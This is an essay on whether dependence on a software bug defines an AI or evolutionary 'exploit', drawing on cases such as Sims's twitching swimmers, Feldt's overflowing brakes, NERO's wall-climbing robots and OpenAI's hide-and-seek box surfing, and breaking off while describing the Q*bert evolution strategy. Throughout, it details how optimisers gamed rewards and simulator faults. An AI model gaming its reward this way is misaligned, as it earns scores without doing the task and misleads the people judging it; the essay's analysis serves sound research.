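# Reliance on Bugs as a Test for AI Exploits

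## The test and what it means for code to be faulty

In 1997 the software researcher Robert Feldt had a computer evolve programs to brake aircraft landing on a carrier. It almost immediately produced programs with nearly perfect scores. They braked so violently that the force was too large for the simulator to store. The stored value rolled over to zero, which the scoring formula rewarded as a perfectly gentle stop.

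*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2020) reports this as one of 32 cases in which an evolutionary search surprised the people running it. The solution was useless for landing an aircraft. A natural explanation is that its score depended on faulty code and would vanish if the arithmetic were corrected. The bug test generalises this explanation into a proposed way to tell when an AI system, or any other search procedure, has cheated at a task instead of doing it. Under the test, a solution is an exploit if its success depends on a bug in the simulator, the game or the program that awards the score.

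Surprise alone cannot show whether an AI has found an exploit or a good solution. When AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, made its 37th move in the second game against the champion Lee Sedol in 2016, Go players wondered whether the operator had put the stone in the wrong place. The move turned out to be brilliant, and players have since adopted the idea. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) includes that story alongside others in which an equally startling result was worthless. Researchers who see a score jump therefore need another way to tell which they have. Looking for a bug is appealing because it replaces a question about what people wanted with a question about code.

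### The parts of an experiment

An optimiser is any procedure that searches for high-scoring solutions. Feldt's was an evolutionary algorithm, which keeps a population of candidate solutions, copies them with random changes, and makes more copies of the better-scoring ones. Many more recent cases come from reinforcement learning, in which an agent (a program that acts) tries things out, receives a numerical reward, and adjusts its behaviour to collect more reward over time. The objective is the quantity that the optimiser tries to increase. It is called a fitness function in evolutionary algorithms and a reward function in reinforcement learning, but the difference doesn't matter here.

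An objective is only a measure of what the researcher wants, and it may be a poor one. Dharna and colleagues imagine a household robot whose owner wants everything put away where it belongs. If the robot is rewarded for reducing visible clutter, it may score well by pushing things under the table.

The environment is everything that a solution interacts with while it earns its score, including the rules, the physics and the interfaces. It usually has several layers, often with different authors:

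- A simulator is a program that imitates a physical or game world, such as Feldt's model of an aircraft, a hook and a cable.
- An emulator is a program that imitates a piece of hardware. With an emulator of the Atari console, researchers can run the original code of a game from the 1980s on a modern computer.
- A wrapper is the code that researchers add around a game or simulator so that an AI system can act in it and receive a score.
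- A grader is a program that checks a submitted answer or piece of code and awards marks.

Problems can arise in any layer, or where two layers meet. The StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge is a wrapper around the strategy game StarCraft II in which learning agents command the soldiers in small battles. Jakob Foerster, one of the researchers, told Dharna and colleagues that in early experiments the rewards rose and the team thought training was going well. When they looked at the battles, they found that the agents had learned to run outside the area where the wrapper controlled them. Control then passed to StarCraft's built-in computer player, which was fairly good and fought the battle for them.

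### Two claims

An exploit is a solution that earns its score in a way that the people who set the task would not accept as doing the task. Researchers also use the terms specification gaming and reward hacking for cases where a system satisfies the literal objective without achieving the outcome its designers intended. These definitions depend on what people intended and would accept, and do not refer to faulty code, so the bug test is a substantive proposal about exploits and could be wrong.

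It could also turn out to be half wrong, since it bundles two claims:

- Sufficiency: if a solution depends on a bug, it is an exploit.
- Necessity: if a solution is an exploit, it depends on a bug.

Dependence means, roughly, that the solution would lose its success if somebody corrected the fault and left everything else alone.

The sufficiency claim lets a researcher reject a result after finding the bug behind it, but it doesn't help a researcher who searches and finds no bug. If the necessity claim is true, a researcher who is satisfied that all the code is sound can accept a strange solution as legitimate, and an engineer who fixes every fault has eliminated exploits. That guarantee would be strong enough to warrant some suspicion.

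Reliance on a bug is not sufficient to make a solution an exploit if the task-setters accept even one solution that depends on a bug. It is not necessary if there is even one exploit in which every part of the code works as its programmers intended. The usual candidate for such an exploit is a boat in a racing game that circles for points and never finishes the race.

In computer security, "exploit" has a narrower meaning, which may make the claim that an exploit must rely on a bug look more obvious than it is. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) describes a security exploit as a script that takes advantage of a vulnerability, typically a flaw in software. In that sense, an exploit without a flaw is close to a contradiction. The claim is interesting only in the wider sense, where people reject a solution because it does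 not do the task.

### How two collections sort their cases

The two large collections of such stories roughly imply the bug test in how they sort their material, but neither states it as a rule.

Lehman and colleagues asked for anecdotes on the mailing lists of researchers who study evolution inside computers. They received 90 submissions and chose 32 anecdotes, which fell roughly into four groups. In "misspecified fitness functions", the objective measured something other than what the experimenter intended. In "unintended debugging", the search found and used a software or hardware bug that nobody knew about. In cases that "exceeded experimenter expectations", the search found good solutions that the experimenters had not considered or had thought impossible. In cases of "convergence with biology", the results resembled something found in nature.

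They come closest to stating the test when they introduce the good solutions, which they call legitimate and contrast with solutions produced by "subverting experimenter intent or exploiting latent bugs". This more or less implies that exploiting a latent bug is enough to make a solution illegitimate. But the "or" suggests that a bug isn't necessary, since a solution could also subvert the experimenter's intent without one. The separate group for misspecified objectives suggests the same.

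Individual cases fit their groups less well. GenProg, a system that evolves repairs for broken programs, scored each candidate in one set of experiments by comparing the candidate's output with the correct output, which the researchers kept in text files. One candidate deleted the files. With nothing left to compare against, the scoring code gave perfect scores to that candidate and all the others. The collection classifies this as a misspecified objective, but most programmers would call it a bug if the code gives perfect scores when the correct output is missing.

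Something similar happened when William Punch and a group of physicists used a genetic algorithm to search for low-energy arrangements of carbon atoms. The algorithm put every atom at the same point in space. The physicists asked, "Why did your genetic algorithm violate the laws of physics?" Punch's team replied, "Why did your physics model not catch that edge condition?" The physicists patched the model, but the algorithm then broke a different physical law, and the physicists ended the collaboration. The collection classifies this too as a misspecified objective because the energy model supplied the score, though it could as easily be called a gap in the simulator.

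The group for bugs has the opposite problem. In one entry, the researchers had deliberately disabled a robot arm's gripper so that it could not open or close. The search found a way to strike a small box so that the impact forced the fingers apart and the gripper closed on the box. That defeated the purpose of the experiment, but Lehman and colleagues identify no faulty code in it. In a neighbouring case, a bug had switched off the main motor of a simulated arm. The search exposed the bug but succeeded in spite of it, because the arm could still reach its target by swinging its elbow until the whole robot turned.

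One of the legitimate solutions looked at first like an exploit. Babak Hodjat's system had to learn rules for forwarding a chosen input signal, and it produced fewer rules than the task seemed to require. The experimenters expected to find a bug in the scoring, but when they checked the solution against every possible input, it was right each time. It needed fewer rules because it relied on the order in which the logic engine happened to evaluate them. That order was a quirk of the engine rather than a bug, and everyone was satisfied with the solution.

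So the four groups seem to record what lesson the experimenters took from each surprise, which tracks the presence of a bug only loosely.

*AI Finds A Way* presents 26 anecdotes, most of them new and first-hand, and divides reward hacking mainly by whether the reward or the environment is at fault, rather than by whether the agent relies on a bug. When the reward is flawed, the agent stays within the intended workings of the environment but pursues the wrong objective. Weaknesses of the environment are glitches, omissions or unplanned interactions that let the agent get round the challenge, even though the objective may be reasonable. The practical difference is that researchers repair a flawed reward by changing what earns reward, and a weak environment by fixing bugs or enforcing limits they had left unstated.

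Dharna and colleagues call the boundary between reward and environment "necessarily fuzzy", since the two together define the task, and they are open about how they classified the awkward cases. In a simulated game of hide-and-seek on an endless plain, the hiders picked up a wall and ran away behind it for ever. The researchers responded by both enclosing the plain and penalising agents that left it, so the case could have gone under either category. Dharna and colleagues put it under environments. They also put the StarCraft agents that ran out of bounds there, because the researchers changed how the boundary of the map worked. If the researchers had penalised the agents instead, the case would have counted as a flawed reward.

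This is a sensible way to organise a collection, but it cannot serve as a test for bugs. The StarCraft agents ran the same code in the same way whichever repair the researchers later chose, so a label that depends on the repair describes more than the code. The environmental group also covers much more than bugs. It includes a physical circuit that was supposed to generate a steady signal but instead picked up radio waves from nearby computers, although no program had gone wrong. *AI Finds A Way* also uses the word "bug" loosely, applying it to the endless plain, though the programmer may have meant to build a plain without edges.

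### Fault, error and failure

Software engineers judge whether code is faulty by comparing it with a specification, which is a statement or understanding of what the program is supposed to do. A bug, or fault, is a place where the program departs from its specification. The specification may be a formal document, a line in a manual, or an expectation so ordinary that nobody wrote it down, for example, that a force should not disappear when it gets large.

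A mismatch between code and a specification makes the code faulty only if the specification governs the code. *Computational Intention*, a philosophical paper on specifications and programs, separates whether two things match from which one governs the other. When a game and its manual disagree, the game has a bug if the manual set out what the programmers were to build. If the manual was written afterwards to describe the finished game, the mistake is in the manual.

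Avižienis and colleagues supply the standard terms for what happens when a program goes wrong. They distinguish failures, errors and faults, which people conflate in everyday talk. A failure is an event in which the service a system delivers to its user deviates from correct service. An error is the part of the system's total state, visible to the user or not, that may lead to a failure. A fault is the actual or supposed cause of an error. They note that "bug" refers to a particular class of fault.

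In Feldt's simulator, the fault was a force calculation that could not hold very large numbers. The error was a stored force of zero when the true force was enormous. The failure occurred when the simulator returned that zero as its result.

A fault can also be dormant, meaning that it produces no error until some input activates it. Ordinary landings would never have activated the fault in Feldt's simulator. A person testing the simulator would try plausible braking programs and see plausible forces, whereas an optimiser tries random changes and produces more of whatever scores well. When an activated fault raises the score, the search moves towards it. This led Feldt to develop ideas about using evolution to find bugs on purpose, which became early work in a field now called search-based software engineering.

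The vocabulary also helps to locate blame. A failure in one component acts as a fault in any larger system that uses it. Feldt's scoring formula received a force of zero and gave high marks for low stress on the aircraft and pilot. The score was wrong, but the scoring code was not faulty, because it did what Feldt had written it to do.

Some philosophers deny that software can malfunction in the sense that a car or a camera can. In *On malfunctioning software*, Floridi, Fresco and Primiero (2014) distinguish two ways for an artefact to go wrong. It dysfunctions when it does its job less reliably or less well than one may justifiably expect of its kind, like a starter motor with missing teeth. It misfunctions when it does its job but has an avoidable harmful side effect, like a camera that takes good pictures but burns the photographer's hand. They argue that judging an individual object faulty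 in either way requires comparing it with normal objects of the same type, and that software doesn't allow this comparison. Every copy of a program carries the same instructions, so if one copy behaves differently from the rest, the cause is the hardware.

Their example is a program that is meant to multiply two numbers but adds them instead. Every copy adds perfectly, so the mistake lies with whoever designed or wrote the program. More generally, the specification may fail to capture the intention, the algorithm may fail to meet the specification, or the programmer may fail to express the algorithm in code.

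Floridi and colleagues do allow a loose, comparative sense in which a whole type of software can misfunction. If one word processor restarts whenever a user switches to a right-to-left language and indents the text, and a rival with the same features does not, something is wrong with the first. Such comparisons could be useful where no specification survives. However, Floridi and colleagues doubt that even this is a genuine malfunction, because it can always be traced to an error of design or specification.

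A computer runs faulty instructions the same way it runs correct ones. Nothing in the running program marks which instructions are faulty, and an optimiser that receives only scores has no information about the difference. Code is faulty because of how it relates to something outside it, such as what its programmer intended. The bug test therefore still depends on what people intended. At best, it replaces the question of what the task-setters intended with the question of what the programmers intended. The second question is often, but not always, easier to answer, and people can disagree about whose intention has authority.

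De Haas and Houkes (2025), in *Can't software malfunction?*, reject the claim that every software failure comes down to a design error. They argue that the claim assumes software is self-contained and determines the behaviour of the machine it runs on, and that neither assumption holds for modern software and computers. Questions about what failed, why, and who could have foreseen it will often have no single clear answer.

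That objection seems right, and it is also a problem for the bug test. In the case of the StarCraft agents, the game may have been working properly when it handed uncontrolled soldiers to its built-in player, and so may the wrapper that controlled soldiers only within a certain area. If each met its own specification, neither had a faulty line of code, yet the combination defeated the experiment. Whether the combination contained a bug depends on whether it had a specification too, perhaps an unwritten one.

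### Four grades of departure

Some programs depart from what people wanted more blatantly than others. Most departures fall into four grades, illustrated below with invented examples.

| Grade | Example | Who would call it a bug? |
|---|---|---|
| Coding slip | A racing game should burn fuel every second, but the programmer typed a plus for a minus and the tank fills as the car drives. | Everyone |
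| Unhandled case | A chess scorer has instructions for wins, losses and draws but none for an abandoned game, which keeps the points of the game before it. | Nearly everyone |
| Known approximation outside its range | A cycling simulator uses a formula for air resistance that its author chose for speeds below 80 km/h, and a rider reaches 900. | Some people |
| Deliberate rule with an unforeseen effect | A farming game pays for every field planted, and a player digs up the seedlings each evening to plant them again. | Few people |

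Only a coding slip is indisputably a fault, because the code doesn't do what its own programmer intended, and the programmer would correct it on sight.

An unhandled case is a missing instruction rather than a wrong one, so one has to work out what the programmer would have said if asked. This is usually easy. Avižienis and colleagues count omissions among human-made faults. Feldt's overflow probably belongs in this grade, because nobody decided that a gigantic force should count as zero, and presumably nobody had considered forces that large.

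People disagree about whether approximations are bugs, because the programmer knew about the inaccuracy and accepted it, typically to make the program run faster. The engineering taxonomy classes these as deliberate faults without malice, which generally come from such trade-offs. According to the taxonomy, people often recognise these faults only after the system has behaved unacceptably. Before the optimiser ran, for example, the cycling simulator's author could have truthfully said that it worked as intended. Lehman and colleagues use the word "bug" for the accumulated numerical error that propelled some evolved swimmers at impossible speeds, even though the method behind it worked well for ordinary motion. Somebody else might say that the swimmers had left the range in which the simulator was accurate.

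All the code in the farming game works as its designers intended, but they had not thought about the shovel. Most programmers would call this a design flaw, but the broad engineering definition of failure covers this case too. Avižienis and colleagues hold that a system can comply fully with its specification and still fail if the specification did not adequately describe what the system was for. They call the cause a specification fault, and they concede that such failures can be "subjective and disputable".

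The test depends heavily on whether specification faults count as bugs. If they do, there is a bug whenever the people who set a task reject a high-scoring solution, because what they specified has fallen short of what they wanted. Necessity is then trivially true of every exploit. Nobody could use it to classify a doubtful case, because the only way to establish that there was a bug would be to find out first whether the task-setters reject the solution, which is what the test was supposed to decide.

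The test is therefore informative only if "bug" keeps its narrower meaning of a program departing from its specification, whether or not the specification is a good one. By this definition, the reversed fuel gauge is a bug, but the farming bonus is not. Whether the abandoned chess game and the 900 km/h cyclist involve bugs depends on how many of an author's unwritten expectations count as part of the specification.

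## Physics-engine faults used by evolved creatures

Every physics simulator approximates, because no computer can follow moving bodies continuously or store their positions exactly. Experiments with simulated bodies therefore keep producing a disputed kind of departure, in which somebody has used a known approximation outside its range. The best-known examples come from Karl Sims, a computer-graphics researcher who worked at the supercomputer maker Thinking Machines in the early 1990s. His film *Evolved Virtual Creatures* (1994), which lasts about four minutes, shows creatures made of blocks that swim, jump, follow a light and compete for a green cube. Sims designed neither their bodies nor their movements.

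### How Sims evolved bodies and controllers together

Sims evolved his creatures' bodies as well as their controllers, whereas earlier researchers had evolved controllers for stick figures drawn by a person. Each creature grew from a genetic description in the form of a graph, a set of nodes joined by arrows. Each node specified a rigid block's dimensions, the type of joint that attached it to its parent block, and how far the joint could turn. Each arrow specified another block to attach, along with its position, angle and scale. If an arrow led back to the node it started from, one description of a segment could grow into a whole tail. Two arrows from the body to the same leg node produced two legs.

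Each node also contained a small control circuit. Sensors measured joint angles, contact and the direction of a light. Artificial neurons combined these measurements using any of 23 functions, including two oscillators that produced a rhythm even when their inputs were constant. Effectors turned the results into forces at the joints. Because the circuit was part of the node, any mutation that duplicated a leg also duplicated its controller.

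A typical population had 300 creatures. The program grew each one, simulated it for perhaps ten seconds and scored it. The best fifth survived, and their offspring replaced the rest. About 40 per cent of the offspring were mutated copies of a single parent, and the others combined two parents' graphs. A run of 100 generations took about three hours on 32 processors.

Sims simulated water by turning gravity off and applying drag to every moving surface in proportion to its area and speed. The swimming score was the speed of the creature's centre of mass, with extra weight on the end of the trial so that a creature could not win with a single push at the start. One jumping score was the greatest height reached by the creature's lowest part. Neither score depended on how the creature produced the motion.

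### Swimmers that gained energy by twitching

A simulator advances its world in short time steps. At each step it calculates the forces, converts them into accelerations, and uses a rule to update velocities and positions. According to Lehman and colleagues, who include Sims, his first simulator used the simplest rule, Euler's method, which keeps velocity and acceleration at their starting values throughout each step. The resulting errors built up when something moved fast. Some swimmers evolved to twitch small body parts very quickly, which gave them free energy from these errors and propelled them at impossible speeds.

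A weight on a frictionless spring is a simplified example of why twitching helps. Sims's own simulation had muscles, drag and many joints. When someone pulls the weight out and lets go, the weight is still at first, and all the energy is in the stretched spring. In reality the spring shortens as the weight speeds up, so the spring loses as much energy as the weight gains. Under Euler's method, the weight doesn't move during the first step, because its velocity at the start was zero, but its velocity changes because the spring pulls on it. At the end of the step the spring is as stretched as before and the weight is moving, so the system has gained energy.

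The algebra shows that every later step adds energy in the same proportion. Let x be the distance of the weight from its resting position, v its velocity, and h the length of a step. Let ω be 2π times the number of oscillations per second, so that the acceleration is −ω²x. Euler's method gives:

new x = x + hv

new v = v − hω²x

The energy, for each unit of mass, is E = ½(v² + ω²x²). Substituting the new values gives:

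new E = ½[(v − hω²x)² + ω²(x + hv)²]

Multiplying out the brackets produces the terms −2hω²xv and +2hω²xv, which cancel. What remains is:

new E = (1 + h²ω²) × E

The true energy of an undamped spring never changes, so the whole of the extra fraction h²ω² is error.

If each step lasts a hundredth of a second, a weight that oscillates once a second gains about 0.4 per cent more energy per step, which compounds to 48 per cent over a second. At five oscillations a second it gains nearly 10 per cent per step, and after one second its energy has grown about 12,000-fold. The exponential growth rate per second is roughly the step length times the square of the angular frequency (hω²), so halving the step reduces the 12,000-fold growth to about 130-fold.

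Drag probably explains why the method looked sound. If drag is proportional to speed, as in Sims's water, and alone would drain energy at a rate d per second, each Euler step multiplies the energy on average by 1 − hd + h²ω². The oscillation grows only if hω² is larger than d. If d is 1 and the step is again a hundredth of a second, oscillations faster than about 1.6 a second grow. Slower ones die away, much as they should, so a person who tested this simulator with a slowly wagging tail would see nothing wrong.

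Muscle strength may also partly explain why the creatures twitched small parts. In Sims's published system, a muscle's maximum strength depended on the cross-section of the parts it joined, while a part's mass depended on its volume. Halving a block's length in every direction reduced the strength of its muscles to a quarter but its mass to an eighth, so the muscles could accelerate it twice as hard. If the earlier version had the same rule, small parts were the easiest to shake fast, and a single oscillator neuron could supply the rhythm.

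Lehman and colleagues say that Sims patched the exploit but give no details. His published system used a more elaborate rule, the Runge–Kutta–Fehlberg method, which samples the forces several times within each step, estimates the error and adjusts the length of the step. Presumably this change of method was the patch. With a close relative, the classic fourth-order Runge–Kutta method, the spring in the earlier example would lose about 0.1 per cent of its energy per second at five oscillations a second, using the same step of a hundredth of a second. That step is realistic, since Sims's published system took between one and five steps in each thirtieth of a second.

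### Jumpers that launched themselves

The jumping creatures used a different fault. Collision code detects when two objects touch or overlap and pushes them apart. Lehman and colleagues report that some creatures knocked the corners of two of their own body parts together in a way that triggered an error in this code, which threw the whole creature into the air.

No real animal could jump by pushing one part of its body against another, because the second part pushes back equally hard and the two forces cancel for the body as a whole. A creature can leave the ground only by pushing on the ground. In the simulation, either the code pushed the two parts with unequal forces, or it created so much energy that the creature then kicked the floor extremely hard. Some of Sims's creatures reportedly grew paddles and travelled by hitting themselves with them, because of a mistake in how the simulated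 world conserved momentum. That mistake would fit the first explanation.

The jumpers are a much clearer case of a bug than the swimmers. Euler's method was right, or nearly right, for most of what the swimmers might have done, but it is hard to think of any situation in which knocking two corners together should launch an animal. Without the code, nobody can tell whether Sims typed something wrong or forgot a rare type of contact, but either way the program didn't do what he intended.

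Sims rejected solutions that exploited physics faults without hesitation. His website links to an outtake reel called "Virtual Creature Bloopers", which he describes as showing unexpected methods of cheating. Tall creatures could also score as walkers by falling over, without any fault in the physics, and he had to prevent this too.

In both of his 1994 technical papers on the creatures, Sims warned that evolving creatures would inevitably find and exploit any bugs that leaked energy, "or even round-off errors". He added that this was a lazy and often amusing way to debug a simulator, though not necessarily the most practical one.

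Round-off errors arise because a computer keeps only a limited number of digits. They differ from errors of method, since a program can implement a perfect formula and still round its results. Pilat, Suzuki and Arita (2012), in *Dealing with rounding error problems in evolutionary physical simulation*, illustrated the effect by simulating a simple creature for a set number of steps from different starting places. The starting place should make no difference on a uniform floor, but computers usually store fractional numbers more precisely near zero than far from it, so the same creature can have slightly different physics in different parts of the simulated world. Few programmers would call this a bug in their own code, but Sims's warning rightly covers it too, because a search that rewards speed favours any source of speed.

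### Soft robots, aircraft brakes and wall-climbers

Sims had to run his creatures on a parallel supercomputer. By 2001 others were repeating the work on ordinary PCs, often using physics engines, which are ready-made programs that simulate how bodies move and collide. Taylor and Massey (2001), in *Recent Developments in the Evolution of Morphologies*, described one such reimplementation and warned of deficiencies in the engines. Experimenters who use somebody else's engine may not know which approximations it makes, or which kinds of motion its developers thought those approximations were good enough for.

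Nick Cheney and colleagues evolved soft robots made of many small cells. Their simulator chose the length of its time step with a rule of thumb. It assumed that a robot with more cells would be less stable and simulated it in finer steps, while a robot with few cells got coarser ones, which saved computing time. As Lehman and colleagues tell it, the robots evolved to have only a few cells, and the exploit then worked as follows:

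1. The small number of cells made the simulator choose a large time step.
2. During a single step, the bottom cells could sink into the ground before the collision code detected any contact.
3. The engine found the cells underground and applied an upward force to correct the impossible position.
4. The force gave the robot energy that it had not spent anything to obtain. It vibrated, and the vibration carried it swiftly across the ground.

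The extra energy from the push can be estimated by assuming that the engine corrects an overlap as if a spring had been compressed, as many engines do. A cell falling at speed v can sink as far as hv into the ground during a time step h before the engine reacts, without slowing down. The imaginary spring then holds energy that did not come from the cell's motion. This extra energy is at most h²ω² times the cell's kinetic energy, the same expression as for the twitching swimmers, except that ω is now the natural frequency of the cell on the ground's spring. If a robot can make its time step ten times longer by shedding cells, it can gain up to a hundred times as much extra energy from each bounce.

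Cheney's team increased the damping on contact with the ground, raised the minimum size of a robot, and changed the calculation of the time step so that cells sank into the ground less. Only the last change corrected the rule of thumb. The minimum size excluded robots for which the rule worked badly, as one would expect if the team regarded the rule as a useful approximation with a limited range.

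In Feldt's aircraft-landing experiment, a simulated aircraft hooked a cable attached to two drums, and an evolved program controlled how hard to press on the drums. The programs soon earned near-perfect scores, even with heavy bombers, which made Feldt suspicious because he had expected to need many generations. He found no bug in the evolutionary algorithm, then traced the fault to how the simulator stored the force where the hook met the cable, which it wrongly recorded as zero.

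The story's title in the anecdote collection describes this as an overflow in floating point, the usual format for fractional numbers. In the standard version of that format, a number that is too large becomes infinity, and an infinite force would have scored terribly. Whole-number counters instead roll over to zero, like the mileage display on an old car; one with 16 binary digits does so after 65,535. The simulator therefore presumably stored the force as a whole number at some stage. The counter worked as the computer's makers intended, which supports treating the overflow as an unhandled case. Lehman and colleagues mention no repair, but storing the force in a larger format or checking for excessive values would have removed the false zeros.

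Over most of the range, braking harder makes the score worse, so approaching the overflow gradually would have been difficult. But a random program that braked as hard as possible from the start could exceed the limit in one step, which may be why the perfect scores came so early.

NERO, short for NeuroEvolving Robotic Operatives, was a video game in which robot soldiers evolved while people played. Players put up walls to teach their robots to go around obstacles. During development, the robots repeatedly evolved a wiggle that let them walk up the walls and over the top. Lehman and colleagues trace the wiggle to a little-known bug in Torque, the commercial game engine the team used to build NERO. The developers closed the loophole before they released the game in 2005, and the robots went back to walking around walls.

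The precise mistake in Torque is unclear. It could be a coding slip or an unhandled combination of movements, but it is hard to see it as an acceptable approximation, since most games need walls that people can't walk up. As with Feldt's brakes and Sims's jumpers, the fault was fairly plain and the people in charge rejected the behaviour. These cases only weakly support the claim that reliance on a bug is enough to make a solution an exploit, because researchers tell such stories when something goes wrong in an entertaining way. If an evolved robot relied on a small fault and still did its job, there would be no story to tell, and quite possibly nobody would notice the fault.

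### Two tricks in hide-and-seek

*Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues, 2019) describes an OpenAI experiment that produced two behaviours that look alike but have different causes. The experiment used reinforcement learning to train two teams of simulated agents to play hide-and-seek in a world of walls, ramps and movable boxes. The hiders gained a point for each moment when all of them were out of sight and lost a point when a seeker could see any of them. The seekers received the opposite. Agents could move, grab objects and lock them in place, but they received no reward for touching objects. The seekers could not move for the first 40 per cent of each game, which gave the hiders time to prepare.

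The hiders and seekers developed strategies in stages as each team adapted to the other. After about 25 million games, the hiders began building shelters from boxes. After another 75 million, the seekers used ramps to get over the walls. Ten million games later, the hiders had learned to drag the ramps to the edge of the play area and lock them there before building their shelter. Baker and colleagues expected no further strategies to emerge.

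The hiders also found a cruder way to deprive the seekers of ramps, which was to push a ramp into a corner of the play area at the right angle so that it went through the wall and out of reach. OpenAI's researchers, whom Dharna and colleagues quote, described this as abuse of the contact physics of MuJoCo, the game's physics engine. MuJoCo, like many engines, allows solid objects to overlap slightly and then pushes them apart. One likely explanation is that a steady push into a corner produced so much overlap that the engine expelled the ramp on the far side of the wall.

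Hiders can keep seekers from using the ramps by locking them far away or by pushing them through the wall. Both are good hide-and-seek, in a sense. But locking the ramps away is clever play, like a child hiding a ladder, while pushing them through the wall relies on a fault in the physics engine. The bug test counts only the second as an exploit, as most people would.

The test works less well for box surfing, which the seekers discovered after 380 million games. They brought a box to a ramp that the hiders had locked, climbed the ramp, stepped onto the box, and rode it across the floor to the shelter.

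A person standing on a crate can't drag it along by pulling on it, because their feet push the crate backwards as hard as their arms pull it forwards. The simulated agents were spheres, and the action "move" applied a force directly to the agent. On the floor this is a reasonable stand-in for walking, since the ground pushes a walker forwards. But the force also applied when the agent was off the ground. An agent on top of a box could therefore move itself along without pushing the box backwards, and if it was also gripping the box, the box moved with it.

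No part of the program malfunctioned, since the physics engine applied the force as the rule specified and calculated the consequences correctly. The designers could have required agents to touch the floor in order to move, but they did not, and Quanta Magazine reported that they had not anticipated box surfing. Surfing therefore belongs in the fourth grade, a deliberate rule with an unforeseen effect. One could argue for the third grade because treating walking as a sideways force is an approximation that holds only on the floor, but it is much harder to argue for a coding slip.

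People who know the experiment well have described surfing in incompatible ways. Dharna and colleagues call it a bug in the physics simulator, but the explanation they quote from OpenAI attributes it to how the agents move. That was part of the game OpenAI had built on top of MuJoCo, so blaming the physics engine seems to be a mistake. Baker and colleagues' own descriptions also conflict. They count surfing as the fifth of six stages of strategy, the sixth being the hiders' response of locking every box before building. OpenAI's announcement refers to strategies "we did not know our environment supported", which is how people talk about features. Yet in the paper's discussion, Baker and colleagues list surfing among "small inaccuracies in the design of the environment", along with hiders running away without limit and agents exploiting errors in the physics, and call for research on ways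 to avoid such unwanted behaviours.

They left surfing in the game. The ramps that went through walls do not appear among the six stages.

### Was Euler's method faulty?

The table below grades the cases. Some grades are uncertain because the surviving accounts describe the behaviour in more detail than the code.

| Behaviour | Repair | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| Sims's swimmers twitch to gain energy | Probably a more accurate integration method | Approximation outside its range |
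| Sims's jumpers knock their own corners together | A patch, details unknown | Coding slip or unhandled case |
| Cheney's soft robots vibrate across the ground | More damping, a minimum size and a new time-step calculation | Approximation outside its range |
| Feldt's programs brake with enormous force | None reported | Unhandled case |
| NERO's robots walk up walls | The team plugged the loophole | Coding slip or unhandled case |
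| Hiders push ramps through walls | None reported | Probably an approximation outside its range |
| Seekers surf on boxes | None; it stayed in the game | Deliberate rule with an unforeseen effect |

The swimmers are the hardest case for the bug test because their simulator correctly implemented Euler's method at each step. The method is standard, and textbooks explain its errors. If the specification was "advance the motion by Euler's method", the program met it fully, even when the swimmers twitched.

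Shortening the time step and running the same behaviour again can distinguish a poor approximation from a coding mistake. In the spring example, the false growth is roughly hω² per second, so it shrinks towards zero as h does. The same code can be made as accurate as needed, provided that the computer is fast enough and rounding errors stay small. A coding mistake doesn't disappear with shorter steps. If Sims had typed a plus for a minus in the drag formula, the water would have pushed swimmers along however short the steps were. By this test, the swimmers and Cheney's soft robots both exploited approximations. Box surfing would survive any reduction in the step, which confirms that numerical error doesn't cause it.

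Even this criterion doesn't quite settle whether there was a bug. Some programmers prefer a variant of Euler's method that updates the velocity before using it to move the body. If the time steps are reasonably short, the spring's energy then fluctuates slightly but doesn't keep growing. In a program that has already calculated the accelerations, the two methods can differ only in the order of two lines. If a programmer intends to write the stable variant but puts the lines in the wrong order, everyone would call the mistake a bug. Another programmer who chooses the plain Euler method on purpose writes exactly the same program, and the same swimmers evolve in it, so only the programmer's intentions determine whether they depend on a bug.

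The method can be called faulty if it is judged by what Sims wanted from the simulator, rather than by Euler's formula alone. He wanted simulated water in which creatures would have to swim, and such water should not add energy. The simulator also had no check to stop a trial when something moved too fast for the method, so one could describe the fault as a missing instruction, much like Feldt's. On this view, the simulator was faulty even though the integration rule it relied on was sound.

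This argument has some merit, but it depends on when the broader specification began to apply. Euler's method may be adequate for an animator who wants a fish to wag its tail. It became inadequate when Sims used the simulator in a search over any motion a body of blocks could produce. His published warning amounts to a stricter requirement for that use, that the physics be reasonably accurate for whatever the creatures can do. He had probably learned this from the creatures' behavior. A standard written after a program has misbehaved is a good guide to the next version, but weak evidence that the first version departed from what its author meant at the time.

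The method therefore seems better described as "used outside its range", and on the narrow definition of a bug, the swimmers probably did not rely on one. They were still exploits, since nobody accepted shaking for free energy as swimming. If that is right, they count against the claim that every exploit relies on a bug. A defender of the claim can avoid this by treating accurate physics as part of the unwritten specification. But every simulator is inaccurate somewhere, so every simulator would then be faulty, and an engineer could not hope to rule out exploits by removing all the bugs.

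## The Q*bert bug found by an evolution strategy

It is debatable whether Euler's method made Sims's simulator faulty, but a video game is more clearly faulty if its second level never appears after the player finishes the first. In the Atari version of Q*bert, the player hops around a pyramid of cubes, changing the colour of each cube by landing on it. Once every cube has changed, the player collects a bonus and moves to the next pyramid. A snake called Coily chases the player, who loses a life by falling off the pyramid.

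Researchers at OpenAI had shown that a specialised evolution strategy could compete with reinforcement learning on Atari games. In *Back to Basics*, Chrabaszcz, Loshchilov and Hutter (2018), from the University of Freiburg, tested whether a very basic version from the 1970s would do as well. They used it to train programs to play Q*bert and seven other games, and were not looking for bugs. The basic version did roughly as well, and one of its networks scored nearly a million points at Q*bert, where the previous best, according to Lehman and colleagues, was about 24,000.

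### How the strategy learned to play

The player was a neural network with about 1.7 million weights, the numbers that determine how it turns an input into an output. Its input was a stack of four recent screen images, reduced to 84 by 84 grey pixels. Its output was a joystick movement, which the wrapper held for four frames of the game. The evolution strategy searched for good weights by repeating four steps:

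1. Make 798 copies of the current network, and add small random numbers to the weights of each copy.
2. Have each copy play one game, and record its score.
3. Rank the copies by score, and keep the best 50.
4. Average the random changes in those 50 copies, counting the better copies more heavily, and apply the average to the current network.

In symbols, let θ be the current weights, εᵢ the random numbers drawn for the i-th best copy, and σ a constant that scales them. The update is:

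new θ = θ + σ(w₁ε₁ + w₂ε₂ + … + w₅₀ε₅₀)

Each weight wᵢ is proportional to log 50.5 − log i, and the weights add up to 1. The best copy therefore counts for about 8 per cent of the average and the fiftieth for about 0.02 per cent. The weights depend only on rank, so a copy that comes first by a million points has the same influence as one that comes first by ten.

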